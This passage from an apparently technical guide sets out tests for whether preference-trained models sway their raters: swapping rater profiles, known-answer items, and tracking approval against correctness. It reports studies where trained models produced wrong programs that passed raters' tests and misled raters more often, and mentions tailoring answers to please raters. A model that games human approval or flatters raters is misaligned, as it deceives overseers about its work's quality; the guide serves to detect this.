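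The number of people needed depends heavily on ρ. If ρ were 0.16, as in the branding example, a developer would need about 260 people instead of 101. A developer should therefore estimate ρ from a pilot study before deciding how many people to hire. Pandita and colleagues could measure the effect of ignoring ρ only because they could track each rater across items in their data sets, which is often impossible in public ones.

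### Swapping the clues to identity

The next test checks whether the model uses the information it has about a rater. The developer gives the model the same question twice, with a different rater's stored profile each time, and compares the answers. This test doesn't apply if a leak test has already found no clue about the rater in the input, because there is nothing to swap.

OpenAI researchers used this method on a large scale to study bias. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer the same opening messages under different stored names. They used only the first message of each conversation because a different answer would have led a real user to write something different next.

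Their results show that one striking pair of answers proves little, so a developer needs many prompts and several answers to each. When a user asked for "5" projects in "ECE", the model's tendency to suggest education or engineering varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

Averages can also hide a problem in one kind of task. An AI grader found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to random English prompts, but in more than 2% of pairs when one older model answered story-writing requests. The grader agreed well with human raters about gender, but less well about race.

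Training does not always make a model treat people more differently. Eloundou and colleagues found that stereotype biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it. They did not measure attempts to please, so a developer should test the model before and after training to see whether the effect of the clues has grown.

The developer also needs to know how much answers vary when nothing changes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models that stand in for survey respondents, changed one detail of a profile at a time and compared the effect with that of rerunning the model. With 100 profiles, reruns alone produced an average standardised difference of about 0.09, so a difference of 0.09 after changing a detail would not be evidence that the change had an effect. The study also reports the unstandardised size of each shift, because a tiny shift that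 is the same for everyone can look large on a standardised scale.

Suppose the model mentions the missing cancellations in 80% of its reviews when the profile is neutral and 60% when it describes the baker as disliking criticism. By the formula above, detecting this difference reliably would take about 80 answers with each profile. This test is much cheaper than the held-out comparison because answers cost little to generate.

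If the answers differ, the developer can test each type of clue separately, as Wang and colleagues did with profiles and memories. They made sure the memories did not contain the answer, so useful new facts could not explain a change in the model's answer.

If the model's answer changes with the rater's profile, that is not necessarily sway, because a café owner and a newcomer may need different explanations. It would be a bad result if raters preferred the answer written for their own profile, without knowing which one it was, while an accountant found it no more accurate, clear or useful for them than an answer written for a different profile.

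Swapping the demographic identity in a prompt may have almost no effect on some models. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) replaced the entire identity in prompts to small Mistral models. In one example, two age groups' real opinions differed by 11 points, but the model's prediction moved by only 1.7. The study measured the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, so it would not have detected a warmer tone.

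Asking the model whether a cue affected its answer is a poor substitute for a swap. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measured the actual effect of cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, by sampling models with and without them. Models predicted these effects significantly better after being trained to do so, so an untrained model's account of what affected its answer may be wrong.

The swap test misses general and pool-specific influence because a habit that appears in every answer appears under both profiles. It may also miss clues in the wording of the question, which are hard to change without changing the question itself.

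### Mixing in items with known answers

Both of the previous tests can miss a weakness that nearly all raters share. To find such a weakness, the developer needs items with a known right choice. For example, raters might choose between a plain review that finds the missing cancellations and a charming one that overlooks them. If many choose the charming review, training on their ratings will reward the mistake.

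The right choice must come from evidence, such as a spreadsheet that someone has checked carefully, and not from the researchers' own preferences.

These items should also look like ordinary work, so that raters do not take special care over them. Gujarat's auditors knew that engineers would repeat a fifth of their readings, but not which ones. A developer could likewise tell raters that some items are checks without saying which.

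Old items can give false reassurance because a model's mistakes change during training. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, but some wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. A developer should therefore keep adding wrong answers from the latest model.

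Known-answer items are more useful for judging a pool than an individual rater. If 5% of 10,000 ratings are known-answer items and raters get 30% of them wrong, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few raters did most of those items. For one rater who has done ten such items, it is about 14 points, so dismissing someone over a few mistakes would mostly punish bad luck.

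This test can detect general influence and errors peculiar to one pool, but only where an answer is right or wrong. It is of little use for detecting excessive warmth in a review that gets every fact right. It also misses rater-specific influence if the items are the same for everyone and contain no clue to who is rating.

### Tracking approval against correctness

The last test repeats those measurements throughout training. In each round, the developer records how often raters approve of the model's answers, how often those answers are correct, and how many wrong answers the raters accept. The result is bad if approval rises without a matching rise in correctness, particularly if raters also accept more wrong answers.

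Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows the pattern. Approval rose but correctness barely changed, and the share of programs that raters misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. When the researchers trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Further training therefore does not inevitably widen the gap between approval and correctness.

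Raters could be missing more mistakes in later rounds because they have changed, rather than the model. To check, the developer can save some answers from the first round and mix them into later rounds. If raters accept more of the mistakes in the saved answers than before, the raters have changed, perhaps because they are tired or trust the model more. If they still catch those mistakes but miss new ones, the model's mistakes have probably become harder to spot. Different raters should see the saved answers each time, because people may remember answers they have already rated.

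Separate records for each rater can narrow the cause further, but developers do not always keep them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data often include the time of each rating but do not reliably identify the rater, and often lack detailed records of who received which tasks. Developers have to save this information from the start because they may not be able to reconstruct it later.

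Tracking cannot reveal a weakness that was already at full strength in the first round, because later rounds will show no change. Like the known-answer items, it also misses sway that does not affect correctness.

### Choosing a remedy

No single test identifies the kind of influence, but the pattern of results can suggest what to change.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | First response |
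|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out raters both accept more wrong answers | General influence | Give raters more time, better evidence or separate factual questions |
| Training raters like the new model more than held-out raters do, and swapping clues changes nothing | Pool-specific influence | Add raters from other backgrounds and lower the cap on each person's share |
| Raters prefer answers written for their own profile, though these are no better for them | Rater-specific influence | Remove the clue, or have outsiders rate those answers |
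| Long-serving raters accept more old mistakes than they used to | A change in the raters | Check working conditions, then give them a break or move them to another model |

More than one of these patterns can appear at once. A developer who finds the first should deal with it before paying for more rotation, because new raters would probably accept the same wrong answers.
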